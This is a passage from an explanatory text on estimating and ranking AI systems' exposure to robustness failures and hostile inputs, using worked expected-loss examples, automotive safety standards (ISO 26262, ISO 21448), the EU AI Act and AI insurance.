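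Companies that can't reverse a decision cheaply can leave a margin for error. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) examines a business that stocks several locations and knows that demand will rise but not by how much. With robust methods, the business orders more stock at the start and relies less on emergency orders later. This makes it less sensitive to a rise in demand, but whether the extra stock is worth the money depends on how much early orders cost compared with emergency ones.

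A fallback model is a safeguard, but it doesn't change baseline exposure. ECMWF began running its own AI model operationally in February 2025 but kept its physics-based model running alongside it, so forecasters can compare the two. A main model and its fallback can share a weakness, as layered fraud checks can. For example, two models trained on the same 40 years of weather could both miss a record storm.

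The fallback can be very simple. An electricity company could decide in advance that if its day-ahead error is more than twice the normal level for three days running, it will switch to forecasting each day's demand from the weather and the previous few days' demand. This method would be less accurate than the main model in ordinary times, but in the second week of a lockdown it would be using data from the first week.

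## Combining the evidence into an exposure rating

An organisation that runs several AI systems has to decide which one to protect first. It may have measured data shift for one system, listed likely attackers for another, and obtained only the vendor's test results for a third. To compare the systems, it needs a common scale, which will always lose some information.

### Three systems and their expected losses

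Suppose an investment company owns a hospital, a parcel carrier and an accounting firm. The hospital's software sorts X-rays so that doctors read the urgent ones first. The carrier's cameras look for damaged parcels. The accounting firm has a language-model agent that reads and pays invoices, and some of the documents it receives contain prompt injections. For each system, the company estimates what a year of robustness failures will cost:

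expected loss = difficult inputs × added error rate × share of errors nobody catches × cost per error

| Invented figures for one year | X-ray triage | Parcel inspection | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult inputs | 4,000 (8% of 50,000 images) | 25,000 (0.5% of 5 million parcels) | 50 hostile documents |
| Added error rate | 15 points | 15 points | 5% |
| Share nobody catches | 10% | 50% | 60% |
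| Harmful errors | 60 | 1,875 | 1.5 |
| Cost per error | €20,000 | €10 | €100,000 |
| Expected loss | €1.2 million | €18,750 | €150,000 |

The added error rate is how much more often a system makes mistakes on difficult inputs than on familiar ones. The company leaves out the mistakes the system would have made anyway, because those are an accuracy problem.

The parcel system receives by far the largest number of difficult inputs but causes the smallest loss. If a hospital refuses to put a price on harm to patients, it can leave its estimate at 60 harmful errors, but it can't compare those directly with stolen money.

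The invoice figure is the least certain, because attackers decide how many hostile documents to send. Each one costs the firm €3,000 on average (5% × 60% × €100,000). If the number rose from 50 to more than 400, the invoice agent would replace the X-ray software at the top of the list. At 1,000 documents, the expected loss would be €3 million.

### Checklists

A checklist can be used without any figures. Someone at the accounting firm could ask "Does the system read text from strangers?" and "Can it move money?", answer yes to both, and know within a minute that the invoice agent needs attention. But a checklist gives every "yes" the same weight. The parcel cameras might get more ticks than the agent, for dirty lenses, low sun, new packaging and worn conveyor belts, even though their errors cost only €10 each.

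Checklists are better for finding hazards than for rating them. *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020) lists 210 variables describing driving conditions, many of them from the codes that American officials use to record fatal crashes. One hazard identified this way is that a car that steers by following the vehicle ahead when lane markings are missing may swerve if that vehicle does. Becker and colleagues meant the list to prompt ideas and warn against treating it as a complete checklist.

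### Matrices

A risk matrix has a row for each level of frequency and a column for each level of severity, and each cell contains a rating such as "high" or "low". It is quick to use, and people in a meeting can see where they disagree.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 problems with the method. One example, taken from earlier work by Cox, compares two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both arguably count as frequent, but the small spills are "negligible" and get a medium rating, while the large one gets a high rating. Yet the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the large one.

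The same matrix would not show the most important change in the invoice example. If the company calls both a harmed patient and a stolen payment "critical", the matrix rates both risks "high", even though the X-ray errors are frequent and one or two thefts a year are only occasional. If the number of hostile documents rises to 1,000, the expected loss rises twentyfold, but the rating stays the same because "high" is the top rating.

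Krisper also objects to doing arithmetic with ranks, which show the order of values but not the distance between them. The objection is strongest against multiplication. Suppose each rank stands for ten times as much as the one below it. A hazard ranked 1 for frequency and 5 for severity then carries the same risk as one ranked 3 for both. Adding the ranks correctly gives 6 for each hazard, but multiplying them gives 5 and 9. Addition works here because adding ranks on a tenfold scale is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities.

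Krisper concludes that analysts should always prefer real quantities with ranges. This goes too far for a team with no data, whose figures would be guesses. Krisper also accepts that no method helps if the team overlooks an important factor, and Krisper's research group was developing a quantitative tool. A team that uses a matrix can avoid some of its problems by defining each level in numbers, such as "10 to 100 harmful errors a year", and by adding a higher level when several systems fall into the top one.

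### Averages and worst cases

Expected losses let us compare very different systems and see how much a figure would have to change to alter the ranking. But an expected loss is an average, and the loss in any actual year may be nowhere near it. If the 50 hostile documents all contain the same attack text, like the copied emails in the letting agency example, the accounting firm has a 95% chance of losing nothing and a 5% chance of losing about €3 million, which could bankrupt it.

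Under a worst-case rule, the company would rate each system by the most serious outcome it considers plausible. This rule suits irreversible harm. It also needs no probabilities, which helps when an attacker's plans are unknown. *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) applies similar reasoning to cars by letting the variant with the greatest potential for harm represent all variants of a model.

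People can imagine a disaster for almost any system. The parcel cameras might miss a damaged battery that later catches fire on a plane. If the company bases the cameras' rating on that scenario, all three systems get the top rating, and the ratings don't help the company decide which to protect first.

For most organisations, expected loss is the best basis for ranking systems. A separate worst-case check considers whether a system's failures in one bad year could ruin the organisation or kill someone. If they could, the system needs a hard limit, such as a cap on daily payments, whatever its rank.

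### How carmakers classify hazards

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in cars, combines three judgements. *Severity* is how badly a failure could injure people. *Exposure* is how often, or for how long, a car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. *Controllability* is how likely the driver or someone else is to avoid the injury by reacting in time.

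| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E), by frequency | Exposure (E), by share of operating time | Controllability (C): people who can avoid harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Less than once a year for most drivers | Not specified | 99% or more |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | A few times a year | Under 1% | 90% to 99% |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or death | Once a month or more | 1% to 10% | Under 90% |
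| 4 | | Almost every drive | Over 10% | |

Each scale also has a class 0, for hazards too slight, too improbable or too easily controlled to need a rating. The three classes together determine an *automotive safety integrity level*, or ASIL, which sets how strict the development process must be. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that hazards whose classes add up to 10 get ASIL D, the strictest level. A sum of 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Below that, ordinary quality management is enough. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) gives an airbag that inflates for no reason as an example of ASIL D.

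Suppose a car's headlights fail on a winding country road at night. Someone could die, so the severity is S3. Kugler Maag, an automotive consultancy, says engineers often assume a passenger car runs for 400 hours a year. If 20 of those hours are on country roads at night, that is 5% of the total, so the exposure is E3. If fewer than 90% of drivers could stop safely, the controllability is C3. The three numbers add up to 9, which gives ASIL C. If tests showed that 92% of drivers could stop safely, the rating would fall to ASIL B.

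The exposure rating can depend on whether it is based on frequency or operating time. Someone who drives over a railway crossing on almost every trip has an exposure of E4 by frequency. But if the crossing takes ten seconds of a half-hour trip, it accounts for about 0.6% of operating time, which is E2. The same hazard could therefore get ASIL D by frequency or ASIL B by operating time. Krisper considers this ambiguity the method's main problem.

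Kugler Maag removes much of the ambiguity by using operating time for faults that matter immediately, such as an engine that stalls on a crossing, and frequency for faults that stay hidden until they matter, such as a broken airbag. Frequency suits the airbag because exposure depends on the number of collisions, not how long they last. People can still disagree about borderline cases, and the standard requires an independent review.

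### Why the classes don't fit unknown hazards

Exposure in ISO 26262 doesn't include how often the fault itself occurs. *Development and Validation of Functional Model of a Cruise Control System* (2016) objects that this can give a rare problem a rating that is expensive to meet. Its cruise control got ASIL C for some hazards mainly because cars spend so much time on city roads and motorways, even though the events that would trigger those hazards were rare.

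The standard's approach makes sense for a broken part. Engineers use the rating to determine how rare they have to make the fault, so assuming beforehand that it will be rare would be circular. (Baseline exposure leaves out safeguards for the same reason.) But this argument doesn't apply to an AI system that fails in glare, because nothing in the car is broken and engineers can't make low sun rarer. Exposure therefore has to include how often the sun is low.

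ISO 26262 was not written for such failures. The part of the standard that contains the classes, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), excludes nominal performance, which is how well electronic systems work when nothing is wrong with them. A second standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from the limits of a working system and from foreseeable misuse. The boundary between the two standards isn't always clear. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the example of a cracked lens that lets in moisture, where a hardware fault and the weather together cause the failure.

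ISO 21448 keeps the three factors of ISO 26262 and adds *occurrence*, the probability of meeting conditions that trigger a failure. This is close to baseline exposure. However, *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) points out that neither standard formally defines the term, so two manufacturers could calculate it differently.

Both standards work best for situations that somebody has already described. Tables from the German car industry association give exposure classes for many ordinary driving situations, but an engineer can't look up a situation that nobody has thought of. Becker and colleagues interviewed experts who find such situations through analysis, simulation and driving on roads and test tracks. The experts agreed that manufacturers are unlikely ever to find them all.

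Dividing hazards too finely can also make them look rarer than they are. Suppose low sun on a wet road dazzles a car's camera about 12 times a year, an exposure rating of E3. An analyst who splits this into 20 narrower situations, by type of road, traffic and season, might find each occurs about 0.6 times a year, which is E1. With severity S3 and controllability C3, the overall rating falls from ASIL C to ASIL A, although the sun dazzles the camera just as often.

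Engineers can roughly estimate how much they have missed. Suppose they take 1,000 difficult scenes at random from a fleet's recordings and sort them by kind. If 40 kinds appear exactly once, the chance that the next difficult scene will be of a new kind is about 40 in 1,000, or 4%. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which statisticians also use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. It assumes that conditions stay the same, and it doesn't measure how dangerous the new scenes will be.

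Finally, a failure is controllable only if somebody can react to it. A driverless car has no driver to take over, so its maker should normally assume C3. The same applies to software that acts before anyone sees the result. An invoice agent whose payments leave the bank within seconds is much harder to control than one whose payments are held until the evening.

### What to write down

An organisation should record the estimates behind its final rating as well as the rating itself. The X-ray software's expected loss of €1.2 million depends on a doctor catching 90% of the added errors. If the hospital stopped checking, the expected loss would rise to €12 million, even though the number of unfamiliar images stayed at 4,000. Someone who had recorded only the €1.2 million couldn't tell which part of the estimate had changed. A single score like the one Shapira and colleagues calculate for attacks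 has the same drawback.

The hospital should therefore keep baseline exposure, the added error rate, the share of uncaught errors and the cost on separate lines, each with a range and its evidence.

| X-ray triage | Low | Best estimate | High | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar images | 5% | 8% | 12% | Sample from the hospital's own scanners |
| Added error rate | 10 points | 15 points | 20 points | Test on labelled images |
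| Share nobody catches | 5% | 10% | 20% | Audit of doctors' checks |
| Cost per error | €10,000 | €20,000 | €40,000 | Past compensation claims |

Multiplying all the low figures gives €125,000, and multiplying all the high ones gives €9.6 million. Both results are improbable because all four estimates would have to be wrong in the same direction. Krisper recommends a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws thousands of random combinations from the ranges. 90% of the results fall between about €350,000 and €3.4 million if each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value and the four quantities are independent and follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale.

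The invoice agent's expected loss runs from €30,000 with 10 hostile documents to €3 million with 1,000. The two ranges overlap so much that the company can't be sure which system is worse, though the single figures differed eightfold. The company can be fairly confident that parcel inspection comes last.

The ranges for the cost and the share of uncaught errors each span a factor of four, compared with about two for the other lines. Auditing more of the doctors' checks would therefore narrow the estimate more than collecting another thousand X-rays.

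The record should include even hazards that have no figures yet. *Risk Management Core* (2023) calls for a hazard log that lists every hazard a carmaker has identified and what it has done about each. An entry such as "portable X-ray machines, not tested" is more useful than a guess that later readers might mistake for a measurement.

### When to reassess

Many organisations review their systems once a year, which may be too seldom for AI. Larry Clinton, president of the Internet Security Alliance, an American industry group, summarises reports from security chiefs in defence, energy, health care, finance and information technology. The chiefs in all five sectors reported that annual assessments can't keep up with systems that retrain, gain new tools and change their behaviour between reviews. The Alliance used AI tools to find the points on which the five reports agreed, which may make the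 agreement look neater than it was. The accounting firm would have this problem if somebody connected the invoice agent to a second bank account the day after its annual review.

A better approach is to name the events that require a new assessment and to reassess before the change takes effect. For the hospital, these could include a new scanner, a new group of patients, or a software update. For the accounting firm, they could include any new permission for the agent or source of documents. Either organisation should also reassess when it weakens a safeguard, because the old loss estimate no longer holds even though the baseline exposure hasn't changed.

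Other triggers are measurements, and their limits can be taken from the calculation. The invoice agent's exposure exceeds that of the X-ray software at 400 hostile documents a year. The firm counts only the documents that staff recognise as hostile, so if they recognise about a quarter, it should reassess when the year's count reaches 100, or about eight a month. Acting sooner would be sensible if several arrive in one week with similar wording, since copied attacks can succeed together.

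Someone also has to be responsible for each trigger. The purchasing department knows about the new scanner months before the person who rated the X-ray software does, so the hospital could require that person's signature before ordering the scanner. An expiry date is still useful in case nobody notices a change.

### What the EU AI Act asks for

The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Among the systems it allows, the strictest rules apply to those it classes as "high-risk". These include AI in certain regulated products, such as many medical devices, and listed uses in fields such as education, employment, access to services and law enforcement.

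A system's place on the list reflects how much it could affect people's safety or rights, not how often it will meet unfamiliar or hostile inputs. The X-ray software would normally count as high-risk because it is a medical device. The list doesn't mention paying invoices, although the invoice agent is the only one of the three systems that anyone is attacking. The list includes software that scores people's credit but exempts software that detects financial fraud, even though users of fraud detection software face constant attacks. There may be good reasons for that exemption, but it doesn't show that fraud detection has low exposure.

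Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Systems that keep learning while in use also need protection against feedback loops, in which biased outputs become new training data. As Tamponi and colleagues observe, the Act sets no metrics or thresholds for these requirements, so a maker of X-ray software can't tell from Article 15 whether losing 15 points of accuracy on unfamiliar images is acceptable.

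Exposure matters mainly under Article 9, which requires providers to identify and evaluate foreseeable risks. A provider could use a record like the hospital's to show which conditions it expected and why it tested for them. The Act doesn't prescribe such a record, and two providers with the same product could reasonably choose different tests.

The Act has applied in stages since August 2024. After an amendment that came into force in July 2026, the duties for the listed high-risk uses start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028.

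Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. When Tamponi and colleagues wrote in late 2025, the EU had adopted only one international document on robustness, an overview of ways to assess neural networks. Another part of the same series, ISO/IEC 24029-3, was in preparation and was due to include tests and metrics, but it also covered only neural networks. The Commission has asked the standards bodies to allow for different sectors and uses, but the planned standards were still mostly general.

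Tamponi and colleagues propose adding standards for particular fields and a shared, regularly updated collection of tests. Providers could suggest new tests, which would help the standards keep up with the technology. But providers have an interest in suggesting tests that their own products pass, so someone independent would need to approve them.

### What insurers cover

A company can also insure against some of the loss. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has offered cover for poor AI performance since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that can pay out when an AI system performs worse than it did when the insurer first assessed it. The insurer needs that first measurement for comparison, so a company that has already recorded its system's performance and operating conditions should find it easier to apply.

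Other insurers are moving in the opposite direction. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for general liability policies, effective January 2026, that exclude claims arising from generative AI. A business may therefore have less cover for a chatbot's mistakes than it assumes, and should check for such a clause when it renews its policy.

The invoice agent shows why insurers might be cautious. Suppose the accounting firm pays the first €200,000 of losses each year and the insurer pays the rest. If the 50 hostile documents succeed or fail independently, the insurer will pay about €27,000 a year on average. If they all contain the same attack text, it will pay about €140,000, five times as much, although the expected loss before insurance is €150,000 in both cases. For an insurer with a thousand customers who use the same model, one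 new attack could lead to a thousand claims in the same week. Before setting a price, the insurer would want to know which model each customer uses as well as how often that customer has been attacked.
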